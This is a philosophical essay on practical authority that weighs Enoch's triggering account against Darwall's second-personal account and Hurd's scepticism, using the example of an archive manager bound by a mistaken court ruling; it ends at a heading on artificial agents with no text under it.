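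Darwall can answer that the sergeant's authority over the private lies behind her order. She had that authority before she spoke, so the private's reason comes from the order and the authority together. The charge of mystery therefore fails if it means that nothing normative existed before the order. But Enoch can now press the second charge, that there is no need to add a special kind of reason. If the sergeant already had authority over the private, then the private already had a reason to do what she ordered, and her order triggered it.

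When you borrow a book, you have a reason to return it if its owner asks, and you have that conditional reason before she asks. You have it because the book is hers, and it would be odd to explain her ownership by your reason. Darwall can likewise grant that the private had a conditional reason to do as the sergeant ordered. He only has to deny that this reason explains her authority.

Enoch could reply that owning a book is just a matter of facts about what the owner and others have reason to do. Having authority might likewise consist in others having certain conditional reasons. But these reasons would have to include the private's reason to answer to the sergeant if he disobeys. Enoch would then have included accountability among the background reasons and would still need to explain it.

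The strength of the redundancy charge therefore depends on which background reasons he relies on. The greater accuracy of courts is a fact about results and doesn't presuppose that anyone has standing. But in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall argues that such facts are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A promise is a better candidate, because it explains why the promisee may complain if you break it. Darwall would say it does so by giving the promisee the standing to demand that you keep it.

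The charge is more convincing for requests, since a friend who declines to read a draft usually owes nobody an explanation. But Lewis argues in his doctoral thesis that Darwall's class of second-personal reasons should be wider. He thinks relations between people who address each other as "you" create several kinds of reasons besides moral obligations, including the discretionary reasons that requests give. If he is right, there could be second-personal reasons without accountability.

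### Whether anyone has standing

Darwall's comparison of his four concepts to "debt", "debtor" and "creditor" can't show that anyone has standing. We could define "witch", "spell" and "bewitched" in terms of one another, and there still wouldn't be any witches. We believe in debts because we know that people borrow money and promise to repay it.

In *Moral reasons of our own*, Lerm (2015) argues that Darwall gives no good grounds for believing in second-personal reasons. People may feel that others can give them reasons by making demands, but they feel this only about valid demands. Lerm considers whether a demand's validity could consist in independent reasons, in authority, or in the second-person standpoint itself, and finds none of these accounts acceptable.

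If independent reasons make a demand valid, then Enoch seems to be right that the reason to comply comes from something other than the demand itself. If authority makes it valid, the explanation is still circular. If the second-person standpoint makes it valid, Darwall has to show that people who take up this standpoint have the authority they assume they have.

Peter interprets Darwall in a way that would avoid this problem. On her reading, your demand that a man get off your foot is valid because the man accepts that you and he are accountable to each other in such cases. His acceptance is an ordinary fact about him. But if it makes your demand valid, he could escape the demand by ceasing to accept that accountability. A slave who accepted his owner's authority would also be bound by it. To avoid these results, Darwall would have to say that a demand's validity depends on what people are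 committed to accepting, whether or not they accept it.

He tries to establish such commitments with his argument about the sergeant. Lerm accepts the philosopher Gary Watson's criticism that Darwall's premises don't entail the equal accountability he wants to derive. Also, having to assume something doesn't make it true. A chess player may have to assume that her opponent will follow the rules, but he might cheat. Similarly, showing that the sergeant can't sincerely give orders without assuming that she has authority doesn't show that she has it.

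Darwall also has a different kind of argument, based on Mill's comparison of duties to debts. Lerm reads it as an inference to the best explanation, on which second-personal reasons best explain why people hold one another accountable. Lerm objects that people also hold themselves accountable, and that observers blame wrongdoers who have done nothing to them. Darwall can say that both do so as members of the moral community. But someone who thinks moral reasons are facts independent of anybody's demands can also explain why people blame those who ignore them, so the practice of blame doesn't settle which explanation is right.

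Korsgaard offers another way into the circle, through the authority people have over themselves. When you notice you are tempted to do something, you can ask yourself whether to do it. If you decide against it, you have in effect given yourself an order, and you are accountable to yourself if you do it anyway. She thinks anyone capable of this reflection already stands in a second-personal relation to herself. This fits Kant's remark, which Darwall quotes twice, that I can recognise an obligation to others only if I put myself under it at the same time. Korsgaard finds it natural to infer that authority over oneself comes first, and that people who make demands of others rely on it.

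Darwall thinks that people discover this authority only by responding to one another's demands. He imagines a naive reasoner who treats his desires as perceptions of what is valuable and acts to bring those things about. This person deliberates intelligibly but never has to think of himself as making laws for himself. Korsgaard replies that such a reasoner's will takes direction from something alien to it. She asks where the value of a state of the world could get its authority over a mind that can question everything put to it. Enoch faces a similar question, because he needs to explain why background reasons bind the people who have them.

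If Korsgaard is right, the circle isn't empty, because everyone who reflects has standing over at least one person, themselves. But she concedes that this isn't enough to explain what people owe to one another. My authority over myself can show that I owe it to myself to treat you well, but she thinks only second-personal reasons can show that I owe it to you. So her argument doesn't establish that a sergeant has authority over a private, or a court over an archive.

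### Where other reasons run out

Peter gives second-personal reasons a smaller role than Darwall, who takes them to be the foundation of moral obligation. She calls them "residual" and thinks they matter when people can't tell from their other reasons what they ought to do. She concedes to Enoch that some cases of robust reason-giving are cases of triggering, perhaps even Darwall's example of the man standing on your foot, but she denies that all of them are.

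Suppose a brother and sister are deciding how to divide the care of their father. He has the longer journey and she has the more demanding job, and neither can work out what division would be fair. She says she can't do more than two days a week and asks him to accept that. They can't tell from their other reasons whether two days is the right number. It seems plausible that her claim gives him a reason to accept two days that he didn't have when they were only comparing journeys and jobs.

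Enoch could describe this as triggering too. Perhaps people who are unsure what is fair already have a reason to accept each other's reasonable claims, so that they can stop arguing and look after their father. That reason has some independent support, because endless argument would be bad for all three of them. Peter needs a case in which no prior reason of this kind explains the claim's force, and uncertainty about what to do doesn't guarantee that such a reason is absent.

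Peter's position also has a consequence that Darwall would reject. If second-personal reasons matter only where people can't tell what to do, they should stop mattering once someone finds out. The passenger who knows that the injured need water more than bandages isn't uncertain about what would help, so on Peter's view it is hard to see how the flight attendant's order could give him a second-personal reason to fetch bandages. Her position plausibly explains how people settle open questions together, but not why anyone should obey a mistaken order.

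### What would decide it

Enoch claims that every valid command has a background reason behind it, so one valid command without such a reason would refute him. For this test to be fair, he can't count "a reason to do what the commander orders" as a background reason when his only evidence for it is that the order is binding. Otherwise he could find a background reason behind any command. He needs a reason that we would have independent grounds to accept, such as a promise or a duty of fairness.

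The flight attendant's order may be such a command, because the passenger knows that she is wrong. We can also remove the other possible background reasons. Suppose the man she orders to fetch bandages is a passer-by who ran over to help, so he never agreed to anything by buying a ticket. He hasn't benefited from her directions, so he doesn't owe her obedience in fairness. Nobody is counting on him for bandages, and fetching water wouldn't confuse the other helpers or encourage them to ignore her. Does he still have a duty to fetch the bandages?

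It seems doubtful that he does. Perhaps he should tell her that the injured need water, but if she won't listen, fetching it does not seem wrong. When we remove the background reasons, the duty seems to disappear too, as Enoch would predict. But Darwall could say that we have also removed the attendant's standing, since her authority may cover passengers but not passers-by. To refute Enoch, we would need a case where she clearly still has the right to give the man orders, but nobody can find any other reason for him to obey.

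## Whether either account answers the sceptic

Enoch and Darwall disagree about what makes a command valid. Hurd doubts that courts issue any valid commands. She thinks practical authority is incoherent, because a command is supposed to stop people from acting on the balance of reasons. She also thinks nothing gives laws the lesser power to add an ordinary reason to that balance.

### Whether triggering avoids the incoherence

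When the grocer raises the price of milk, her customers can weigh the extra cost against how much they like milk, without setting any reasons aside. Hurd sees no paradox in a new reason that people can weigh alongside their other reasons, so her charge of incoherence doesn't apply to a court that only triggers a weighty reason to keep the records.

Triggering also suggests a reply to Hurd's dilemma that either an order could make any act rational or something other than the order has to justify the act. She compares this to the old question of whether God's commands are right because he gives them or he gives them because they are right.

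But an order could justify an act in combination with something else. A higher price and a reason to save money can together make it rational to buy less milk. The price isn't enough alone, since some customers may have no reason to save, and neither is the reason, since a customer who had it last week rightly bought two bottles at the lower price. Similarly, if the archive has agreed to do as the court rules, the agreement and the ruling could together make it rational to keep the records, though neither would be enough alone. The agreement would also limit what the court could make rational, since it covers retention periods and not kamikaze missions.

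This reply covers reasons that the manager can weigh. But Enoch defines authority as the power to give duties robustly, and he thinks the power to give quasi-protected reasons is enough for authority. Ehrenberg, in *You Might be an Anarchist if …*, points out that a quasi-protected reason has two parts, and that a court would have to trigger both. The manager would need a background reason to keep the records for whatever period the court sets, and another to set certain opposing reasons aside once it has ruled. Triggering explains how the second reason could start to apply when the court rules, but not how such a reason could be rational, which Hurd denies.

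It matters whether the court can give the manager a reason of this kind. Suppose the records name a hundred people, and the ruling outweighs their privacy but does not exclude it. If the records named a hundred thousand people, privacy might outweigh the ruling. If the ruling instead excludes privacy, the number of people makes no difference, at least until the case is so extreme that the court no longer has authority over it.

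Hurd considers whether a command might exclude only some reasons. When the mother orders her son to take the umbrella, she may exclude his embarrassment but not the fact that the umbrella belongs to someone else. Hurd asks how the son could tell which reasons are excluded, and assumes he would have to work out, for each kind of reason, whether he would do better in the long run by ignoring it. He would then have to weigh all the reasons he was supposed to ignore, many times over. She makes a similar objection to Stephen Perry, who proposed that commands reduce the weight of opposing reasons instead of excluding them.

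Hurd's objection has force if a court's authority depends on its accuracy. But if it depends on fairness, and the archive ought to accept the result of a hearing where both sides had their say, the manager can tell what the ruling excludes by asking what the hearing was about. The archive's lawyers argued that privacy mattered and that the statute required five years, so the manager may not reopen those questions on her own. Nobody asked the court what to do if thieves were about to seize the files, so the ruling doesn't stop her from considering that. Hurd herself describes court judgments this way when she says that people take an order to pay compensation as a reason not to act on the arguments they made at trial against paying.

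If there is such a duty of fairness, it can be rational to follow the ruling without reweighing those arguments. Hurd could reply that fairness is then just another weighty reason, so the manager is still acting on the balance of reasons. Enoch could accept this, because he doesn't commit to one view of what duties are. The charge of incoherence is therefore a weak objection to his account, provided that the manager has a background reason of the right kind.

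### Whether a triggered reason is a new one

Ehrenberg argues that Enoch is closer to the sceptic than he realises. Ehrenberg thinks that anyone who explains reason-giving as triggering is committed to philosophical anarchism. He takes this term from Robert Paul Wolff and uses it for the view that law can't create obligations, not the view that the state should be abolished. Such an anarchist can accept that law directs how people meet obligations they already have. For example, people may already have a duty to support public services, and a tax law sets a deadline in April for doing so.

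Ehrenberg's argument relies on Enoch's wide-scope reading of conditional reasons, on which the condition is part of what a person has reason to do. If the court's ruling gives the manager a reason, she already had a reason to keep the records for as long as the court requires. Ehrenberg infers that this reason had all its force before the court ruled, so the judges changed a fact, as the grocer does, but added no force. He also thinks it follows that people are born with every reason they will ever have, in conditional form. He reports that Enoch accepted this in correspondence.

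Enoch might answer that courts can at least create new duties, since he thinks a duty can come from reasons that weren't duties beforehand. Ehrenberg replies that this doesn't help if each of the reasons that make up the duty already had its force. Enoch also can't say that a conditional reason has no force until its condition is met, because that would leave only the narrow-scope reading, which he thinks can't stand on its own.

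Ehrenberg thinks Raz can probably avoid anarchism. Raz can say that people's existing reasons justify the legislature in setting a tax deadline without supplying all of the deadline's force. The law would then give people a new reason to ignore certain excuses for paying late. Ehrenberg admits that it remains somewhat mysterious how such a reason comes about. Monti's view that people give reasons directly would also avoid anarchism, but it would leave the same mystery.

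Ehrenberg seems to be right about what Enoch's view implies, given this definition of anarchism. But it doesn't follow that Enoch agrees with Hurd. Suppose two archives hold the same records, and both managers know that the statute requires them to keep the records for five years. A court has mistakenly ordered one of the managers to keep them for seven. Hurd thinks the order makes no difference in itself to what that manager ought to do. Enoch thinks it can make a difference, if the manager has a background reason that covers mistaken rulings. They disagree even if Enoch grants that all the normative force was there before the order.

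Ehrenberg's standard is also hard for anyone to meet. Enoch says that states create duties the way people do when they make promises and requests. If triggering explains promises too, someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch creates no new reason in Ehrenberg's sense, though the promise still changes where she ought to be at noon. The manager wants to know whether the ruling likewise changes what she ought to do.

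Hurd's own standard is less demanding. The kind of background reason Enoch describes could meet both her conditions, since it needn't depend on the merits of the particular law or exclude people's other reasons.

### The archive in four situations

Enoch has explained how a ruling would give the manager a reason if she had a suitable background reason. He hasn't shown that she has one, so Hurd's second argument remains. We can test the possible background reasons by making the archive's case harder in stages. Suppose that a tenants' association wanted the records for its members' lawsuits, took the archive to court and won. Each of these situations adds to the one before:

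1. **The ruling may be right.** The manager disagrees with the court but might be mistaken. The association's members have planned their lawsuits around the seven-year period, and an auditor would notice if the records were missing.
2. **She knows that it is wrong.** She has found that the court relied on a repealed amendment, and that the statute requires five years.
3. **Nobody relies on it.** The lawsuits are over. Nobody else needs the records or has made plans that depend on the ruling.
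4. **Nobody will find out.** The auditor no longer checks these boxes, and she could delete the records without leaving a trace.

In the first situation, the ruling is evidence about the statute, so even a sceptic could think the manager should keep the records to be safe. That reason is absent in the second situation, because the court would have made the same mistake whatever the statute required.

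The members' expectations still count in the second situation. The members may have put off copying documents because the court said the records would be there. Hurd can accept this reason, because she thinks promises give people a reason not to harm those who rely on them, and the same could be true of rulings. But the reason disappears once nobody relies on the ruling.

In the third situation the archive still faces a fine. Ehrenberg explains how someone who reduces practical authority to theoretical authority would treat sanctions. Officials control the means of punishment, so they are best placed to report how they will use them. The manager learns from the ruling what the officials intend to do, and her reason to comply is the interest she already had in avoiding a fine.

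The archive faces a fine for deleting the records in the sixth year because the court ruled, whereas rain falls whether or not anyone forecasts it. The court's ruling changed the facts, as the grocer did, rather than only providing evidence of them. The same is true of the members' plans. If sceptics literally mean that directives are never more than evidence, triggering shows that they are wrong.

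This helps Enoch only a little, since a robber can also change the facts. Taken literally, Hurd's definition of influential authority covers the robber too. A sceptic can retreat to the claim that a ruling gives people no reason to comply apart from its merits and what others will do because of it. Even that narrower claim is a serious challenge to courts, which claim that people should also comply for some other reason.

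In the third situation, the example the archive sets also matters. Ehrenberg reports that the legal philosopher John Finnis thinks people have a reason to comply with some bad laws because they need to avoid being seen breaking the law of an otherwise valuable system. If people learned that the archive had ignored a court, they might ignore courts in worse cases. But as Ehrenberg points out, this gives nobody a reason to comply when disobedience would stay secret, so in the fourth situation the danger of setting a bad example disappears along with the fine.

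| Background reason | May be right | Known to be wrong | Nobody relies on it | Nobody will find out | Could Hurd accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ruling is evidence about the statute | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Others have relied on it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, to avoid harming them |
| The archive would be fined | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as a cost of deletion |
| Others might follow a bad example | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, to avoid the harm |
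| The procedure was fair | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | No |
| The parties are political equals | Yes | Arguably | Arguably | Arguably | No, except for its results |

In the fourth situation, none of the reasons that Hurd could accept remains, and she rejects the two that might remain. If neither is a real reason, the manager may delete the records, and privacy gives the manager a good reason to do so.

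The philosopher Peter Singer offers a version of the argument from fairness. Hurd describes it only in a footnote, because she thinks it fails for the same reasons as the argument from reciprocity. According to Singer, democratic procedures are a fair compromise that lets people settle disagreements without force. Anyone who disobeys deprives the others of their say under that compromise and leaves them with no remedy but force. In the fourth situation, the manager has still deprived the association of its say, even though there is no danger of force because the association won't know that she has disobeyed.

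Hurd's objections to reciprocity are weaker in this court case than they are against legislatures. The archive took part in its case, unlike citizens who stay out of politics. Ending the dispute can also benefit both sides, even when the court gets the answer wrong. It seems unfair for the archive to ignore a mistaken ruling in favour of seven years if it would have held the association to a mistaken ruling in favour of five.

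This argument has two limits. First, the association took the archive to court, so the archive may have argued its case only to avoid losing by default. Defending itself is therefore weaker evidence that it accepted the procedure than bringing the case would have been. Second, a fair procedure may include a way to correct mistakes. If the manager can still appeal, fairness gives her a reason to do so before deleting anything, but it is less clear what fairness requires if the court refuses to look at the repealed amendment.

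The argument from political equality doesn't depend on whether the archive accepted the procedure. The manager and the association's members disagree about what the statute requires, and none of them has a better claim than the others to decide. If she acts on her own reading, she settles the question for everyone and takes a power over them that she wouldn't let them have over her, and acting in secret doesn't make this better.

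The obvious reply is that in the last three situations she isn't imposing a mere opinion, because she knows that the statute requires five years and anyone could confirm this by looking up the repealed amendment. It is hard to see why treating the members as equals requires her to go along with a mistake they could discover for themselves. The argument from equality is therefore more convincing when people reasonably disagree about what a statute means than when a court has overlooked a plain fact.

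Hurd would ask why anyone should care about fair procedures or equal power apart from the better decisions they produce. If someone said that the association would have a complaint in the fourth situation, she could answer, as she does about promises, that the complaint shows what people expect of one another, not that they have a reason to do what is expected. She could add that the fourth situation is hard to take seriously, because people who think nobody will find out are often wrong, and a manager with good habits would feel uneasy about deleting the records even without a reason to keep them.

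These may explain the unease, but they don't show that it is mistaken. The argument from fairness seems to show that the manager has some reason to keep the records, at least if the archive willingly put the question to the court. It doesn't show that this reason outweighs the privacy of the people named, and it might not apply to an archive that never wanted the hearing. So Enoch can answer the sceptic in some cases, but only with a claim about fairness that his account of reason-giving doesn't supply.

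### Whether anyone has to accept the court's standing

Darwall's account isn't incoherent in the way Hurd alleges. If the court really has the standing to demand that the manager keep the records, she can still think about privacy while recognising that it wouldn't be an adequate answer if she deleted them. Her lack of an adequate answer is then part of what makes deleting them wrong.

A sceptic can agree with everything Darwall says about the concept of authority and still deny that any court has authority. She can accept that practical authority requires accountability, that the financial adviser lacks such authority, and that courts claim to have it. Hurd could even welcome Darwall's argument that a court's accuracy is the wrong kind of reason for authority, since it removes what Raz took to be the main support for courts' authority.

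Darwall's answer is nearly the same in all four situations. If the court has standing, the manager is accountable for keeping the records in each of them, because its standing doesn't depend on whether it was right this time or on whether anyone relies on the ruling. Even if nobody will find out and the court will never ask, she owes it an answer and can still hold herself responsible. If the court has no standing, she has only the reasons that Hurd accepts, none of which applies in the fourth situation.

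Darwall therefore needs a reason to think that this court has standing. He wants a justification that respects people's equal authority to make demands, and this leads him back to fairness and equality. However, he would use them to support the court's standing rather than as reasons to comply.

He might argue that the manager and the association's members can make demands of each other about the records, but that neither side may impose its reading of the statute, since neither has authority over the other. On this argument, a court that hears both sides lets them settle the matter without either giving orders to the other.

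Even if this is right, it shows only that someone other than the two sides should decide, not that this court may. A retired judge might be just as impartial, but she couldn't order the archive to keep its records. Darwall would have to explain how the court differs from her, perhaps by pointing out that the community already brings its disputes there. A sceptic would reply that this shows only that people treat the court as having authority, not that it has any.

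The sceptic can also object to the first step. If the statute requires only five years, the association's legal demand for seven was mistaken from the start, and the manager who deletes the records does nothing the association was entitled to prevent. Darwall can answer that even people with valid claims are not always entitled to enforce them on their own. That is plausible when one person wants to take something from another by force, but it applies less clearly to a manager who only wants to delete records in her own archive.

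So Darwall, like Enoch, doesn't answer Hurd's second argument, but he better explains what is at stake in it. If Hurd is right, the court can still punish the manager, and might have good reasons to, but it can't truthfully say that she owed it obedience.

### How far the sceptic can rely on evidence

Hurd's alternative is to treat laws as evidence of what people ought to do. This depends on a sharp contrast between evidence and reasons for action, and one of the views in Star and Delmas would blur that contrast. They propose a minimalist conception of practical authority as simply normative authority over action. On this conception, any fact that gives people reasons from outside themselves has some authority. For example, the fact that someone in front of you is in pain directs you to help her, even if she has said nothing.

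Star, who wrote this part of the article, plans to develop it using a theory of reasons he first defended with Stephen Kearns in 2008. On that theory, a reason to do something is, roughly, evidence that you ought to do it. If so, a sceptic who says that the ruling is evidence that the manager ought to keep the records has admitted that it is a reason to keep them. This would be true even if the court were unreliable and the ruling raised her estimate only from 10% to 21%. The court's ruling would also be the source of the reason, since a ruling for eight years would have been evidence that she ought to keep the records for eight years.

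But this gives courts less than they claim. The professor's advice would be a reason of the same kind, and nobody thinks she can give orders. Once the manager has found the repealed amendment, the ruling is no longer evidence about the statute, so the manager has no more reason to comply than Hurd would allow. The theory changes what we should call the ruling in the first situation, but it doesn't make the ruling's content binding in the other three.

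A sceptic might also worry that authority over belief raises the same problems as authority over action. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler 2014) discusses Zagzebski's view that the two are parallel, and that an expert's testimony can give people pre-emptive reasons for belief. McMyler agrees that there is a parallel, but doubts that pre-emption explains it.

Raz thinks of a pre-emptive reason as a reason not to act for certain other reasons. This makes some sense for action, because a person might have reason to act, or not to act, for a particular reason. But a reason for belief bears on whether something is true. A reason not to base the belief that the statute requires seven years on certain other reasons wouldn't bear on whether anything is true, so McMyler tentatively concludes that there are no pre-emptive reasons for belief. He assumes for the sake of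 argument that there can be such reasons for action, though he suspects similar considerations might count against them too.

Someone could doubt one kind of authority without doubting the other, by accepting pre-emptive reasons for action and rejecting them for belief. This wouldn't weaken Hurd's position, since she already objects to Regan's view that people should let a directive replace their other evidence. It would do little to weaken Regan's either, because a client who knows that her lawyer's advice came from law books can avoid counting the same evidence twice without having a special reason to exclude anything.

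McMyler thinks authority over belief and authority over action may be alike in how they distribute responsibility. A driver can let a GPS device replace his own judgement about the route, but he isn't obeying it, and he can't give it any of the responsibility for where he goes. An expert who tells someone what is true takes on some of the responsibility for that person's belief. McMyler suggests that someone who gives an order may similarly take on some of the responsibility for what the other person does.

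Hurd can accept that responsibility shifts in this way when someone gives advice. If the manager deletes the records because the professor misread the statute, the professor is partly to blame. But if the manager knew the advice was wrong and followed it anyway, she couldn't shift the blame to the professor.

Suppose that in the fourth situation the manager keeps the records anyway, and a leak in the sixth year harms some of the people named in them. They ask why she kept them when she knew the law didn't require it. She answers that she told the court about its mistake, and that it refused to change the ruling. That seems to be at least part of an adequate answer, and the judges seem to bear some responsibility too. Hurd can't explain this by saying that the manager had reason to fear a fine, because nobody would have found out if she hadn't kept them. Hurd would have to say that following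 the court was no better an excuse than following a professor the manager knew to be wrong.

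## Whether courts and legislatures meet the conditions

Enoch and Darwall both start from cases in which one person speaks directly to another. In Enoch's, someone asks a friend to read a draft, and in Darwall's, someone tells a man to get off her foot. A court may consist of several judges who issue written orders to organisations, and legislators pass statutes for millions of people they will never meet. Even if people can give each other reasons in the ways Enoch and Darwall describe, it doesn't follow that institutions can.

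### Legal reasons and genuine reasons

When a judge tells the manager that she must keep the records, he seems to mean more than that a rule requires it. But even if judges always endorse the laws they apply, that doesn't seem to make a legal reason a genuine reason. Enoch compares "legally valid" to "fashionable". In some circles, people call a dress fashionable only if they approve of it. Someone who despises fashion can still disagree with them about whether the dress is fashionable, so approval doesn't seem to be part of what the word means. Similarly, a judge and an anarchist can disagree about whether the statute requires keeping the records for seven years, and mean the same thing by "requires".

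Enoch borrows another example from Raz, in which a Catholic expert in rabbinical law advises an Orthodox Jew on what that law requires, while thinking that the Orthodox Jew has no genuine reason to follow it. Even officials who are committed to a legal system needn't endorse every rule in it.

Enoch therefore rejects the view that law necessarily gives people genuine reasons. One possible law that gave nobody a reason to comply would refute this view, and he thinks such laws are obviously possible. Since laws give genuine reasons only sometimes, he doesn't expect a single explanation of how they do so. Some laws trigger people's reasons to avoid punishment, while others solve coordination problems or create expectations that it would be wrong to frustrate. For example, an archive might file its tax return to avoid a fine and label its boxes in the official format so that other archives can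 read the labels. It might have no reason to obey a law requiring it to destroy evidence of a minister's crimes.

This modest view avoids a standard objection to explaining law by its sanctions. A society of angels might have laws but need no punishments, so sanctions can't explain all the reasons that laws could give. They can still explain some of the reasons that laws give actual people.

Legal philosophers often follow Raz in saying that the law claims to give people reasons. Enoch finds this unhelpful, since the law isn't a person and can't literally claim anything. On Raz's more precise version, a person isn't legally exempt from doing what the law requires just because her other reasons, on balance, favor not doing it. The manager couldn't defend herself in court just by showing that deleting the records was best on the whole. But Enoch points out that the same is true of chess, whose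 rules forbid a player to castle out of check however good his reasons outside the game.

### Whether lawmakers have the right intentions

A law can trigger reasons whatever its makers intended, just as the grocer can by raising the price of milk. Robust reason-giving requires someone who intends to give others a reason and wants them to recognise that intention. Enoch thinks an absolute monarch could do this by issuing laws as commands, but he isn't sure that modern law can, because "there is something personal about robust reason-giving" and modern law is mostly impersonal. He concludes only that if laws give reasons robustly, this must be because of the legislature's intentions, so the legislature must be capable of having them. He leaves open whether a collective body can have intentions.

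Suppose 300 legislators voted on the bill that became the archive's statute. The bill included a hundred retention periods, and hardly any of them noticed the one for these records. The legislators could still have intended to bind archives to whatever periods the bill contained, just as a busy general can intend soldiers to obey an order he signed without reading. That intention would probably be enough on Enoch's account.

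Suppose most legislators voted for a bill on archives only because their party told them to, and had no view about whether it should bind archives. The bill would still be law, and could still trigger reasons. On Enoch's account, however, the legislature might not have exercised authority over archives, even though it acted in public just as a more attentive legislature would have. It seems odd for a legislature's authority to depend on private attitudes that no archive could check. Enoch could avoid this by saying that the vote itself establishes what the legislature intended, but he would then need to explain how groups form intentions.

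Customary law is a clearer case, because it may have no lawmaker. Suppose fishing boats in a village have taken turns at the best berth for generations, and local courts treat this custom as law. A skipper who goes out of turn frustrates the other skippers' expectations, so the custom can trigger a reason for her to wait. Enoch thinks customary law can't give reasons robustly, because nobody issued it with the required intentions.

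Leslie Green pointed out to Enoch that this might rule out far too much. Many legal philosophers accept Hart's view that officials identify the law by a "rule of recognition", such as the rule that whatever parliament enacts is law. This rule is usually thought to be a custom among officials. If customs can't give reasons robustly, and every law depends on a custom for its validity, it may seem that no law can either.

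Enoch replies that this follows only if we assume a "robust-out-robust-in principle", that nothing can confer the power to give reasons robustly unless it has that power itself. He sees no reason to accept this principle, because robust reason-giving is a kind of triggering and customs can trigger reasons. The villagers might also have a custom of letting the oldest skipper settle disputes about the berth. Although the custom has no intentions, it may give the other skippers a reason to do as she says, and she can intend to bind them.

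The same reply explains how police officers could have authority even if legislatures don't. Enoch has no doubt that an officer who shouts "pull over!" can give a driver a reason robustly. The officer has the required intentions, and the law can give him the power to bind drivers whether or not legislators have such intentions. A court that orders one archive to keep its records is more like this officer than like a legislature. The judges may disagree about why the archive should keep the records, but each can intend the archive to keep them because of their order.

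### Who holds whom accountable

Darwall's account doesn't require anyone to have such complicated intentions. A man can be accountable for standing on your foot before you have demanded anything of him. Similarly, the other skippers may be entitled to complain about someone who jumps the queue, even though nobody laid down the custom. But his account does require someone with the standing to hold people to the law, and who has that standing differs between criminal and civil law.

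In criminal law, officials hold offenders responsible on behalf of the moral community, and Darwall thinks they inherit their authority from it. A victim of theft may forgive the thief, but the thief has also failed to respect a demand that everyone makes. Darwall thinks punishment is legitimate only if it respects the offender's authority as well as everyone else's, so that the offender could reasonably be expected to accept it. Punishment isn't legitimate merely because it would deter others.

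In tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligent injury, the victim has a claim to compensation. Darwall says the victim can choose to press this claim or waive it, but must go through the courts to press it. When judges order compensation, they give effect to the victim's standing as well as exercising their own.

Enoch's conditions don't show who can release the archive from its duty. Suppose the statute gives the members of the tenants' association a claim to have their records kept. Once their lawsuits are over, the manager could ask them to waive it, and perhaps ask the court to lift its order. But if the statute protects the public, the members can't release the archive by themselves. The judges might have the same intention to bind the archive in both cases.

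In *How an Understanding of the Second Personal Standpoint Can Change Our Understanding*, the legal theorist Kar uses Darwall's ideas to revise Raz's theory of legal authority. Raz thinks people must be able to identify the law without working out what they morally ought to do. A law that told people only to do what they ought to do anyway would seem to give them no guidance. Kar replies that such a law could still make a practical difference, because breaking it would give some person or group the standing to bring a legal claim.

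His main example is contract law. A builder who promises to repair the archive's roof for a fee ought to keep his promise even without contract law. The law entitles the archive to sue him if he doesn't, so it changes how the archive may respond, even if it doesn't change what he ought to do.

Kar also points out that American courts decide a claim only if the person bringing it has standing in the narrower legal sense, meaning the right to bring that particular suit. He adds that we wouldn't know what to make of a judge who said the defendant was legally obligated to compensate the plaintiff and then ruled for the defendant.

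His proposal explains private legal claims well, but it fits some other legal duties less well. A country's highest court seems to have a legal duty to apply statutes correctly, although there may be no court in which anyone could bring a claim against it for failing to. Kar also says he is describing the structure of legal obligations, not which ones we have. Darwall likewise allows that legal obligations are second-personal in form whether or not anyone has genuine authority to impose them, so neither description answers Hurd.

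### An order and a reading of the statute

When the court decided the association's case, it ordered the losing archive to keep its records for seven years and explained that the statute requires seven years. The order applies only to that archive. The explanation seems to apply to every archive with similar records, but the judges presented it as a report of what the legislature had already required.

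Rosen (2014), in *Two Logics of Authority*, distinguishes epistemic from decisionist authority. People accept epistemic authority because they think the person who has it is more likely to be right, and decisionist authority for other reasons, such as consent, fair procedure or the need to coordinate. If people discover that an epistemic authority has made a mistake, they lose their reason to follow it on that point, but they can recognise a decisionist authority's mistake and still think they should respect its decision. Rosen is describing how people treat authorities, not arguing that they are right to do so.

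The court's order looks mainly decisionist, since the losing side is supposed to obey it even after finding an error. The court's reading of the statute looks mainly epistemic. But Rosen thinks authority is rarely purely one or the other, and the reading has a decisionist side too. If later courts will follow the reading, tenants and archives can plan around the same period, which is useful even if the court chose the wrong period.

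The judges' audience also matters. Kar discusses the linguist Peter Tiersma's work on how American judges moved from announcing decisions aloud in court to writing authoritative texts. A judge speaking to the two sides can leave out anything they both know. A reader who treats the decision as a general statement of law may miss what the judge assumed. In the association's case, for example, both sides might have assumed that the amendment was still in force and argued only about what it meant. The court might then have answered their question well but given poor guidance to an archive that knew about the repeal.

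### The manager as a party and as a bystander

Suppose first that the manager's own archive lost the case. The judges' order is then an attempt to robustly give the archive a duty, and fairness may supply the background reason the order needs. On Darwall's account, if the judges had the standing to make their demand, the manager must comply until they withdraw it.

Now suppose the association sued an archive in another city, and the manager has only read the court's opinion. Although the judges never mentioned her, that alone doesn't prevent them from binding her, since someone who puts up a "no smoking" sign can intend to bind whoever walks in. But judges who sincerely say they are only reporting what the statute already meant are, in Enoch's terms, trying to point out a reason she already has, not to give her a new duty. If the statute requires only five years, she has no such reason.

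The opinion may still change her reasons in the way the grocer does. Tenants in her city may start to rely on the seven-year period, and a court may be more likely to fine her for deleting records in the sixth year. These could be good reasons to keep the records, but if the judges triggered only these reasons, they haven't exercised authority over her in Enoch's sense.

The judges might instead have intended their reading to bind every archive. In that case they tried to give her a duty, but a background reason that would make the attempt succeed is harder to find. She never agreed to let them decide the question, and she had no chance to tell them about the repealed amendment. The court's accuracy gives her little reason to follow it once she knows about its mistake. That leaves the value of having all archives follow the same period, which is a reason to comply only if other archives are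 following the court's reading.

Darwall can explain the difference between her two situations more simply. In the second, the court has made no demand of her. If the legislature had the standing to make demands of archives, she is accountable for doing what the statute requires, and keeping the records for five years is enough. If a tenant sues her for deleting them in the sixth year, she can cite the repealed amendment in her defence. She couldn't use that defence when the order was addressed to her own archive.

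This defence might fail if later courts had to follow the first court's reading even when it was wrong. She would then be legally accountable for keeping the records for seven years, although no court had heard her side. For Darwall, holding her accountable in this way would have to be justifiable to her. The benefits of a settled rule might justify asking her to follow a mistaken reading until she could challenge it. It would be much harder to justify holding her to it permanently because an archive in another city had missed the repeal.

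## Whether an artificial agent can be given reasons in Enoch's sense

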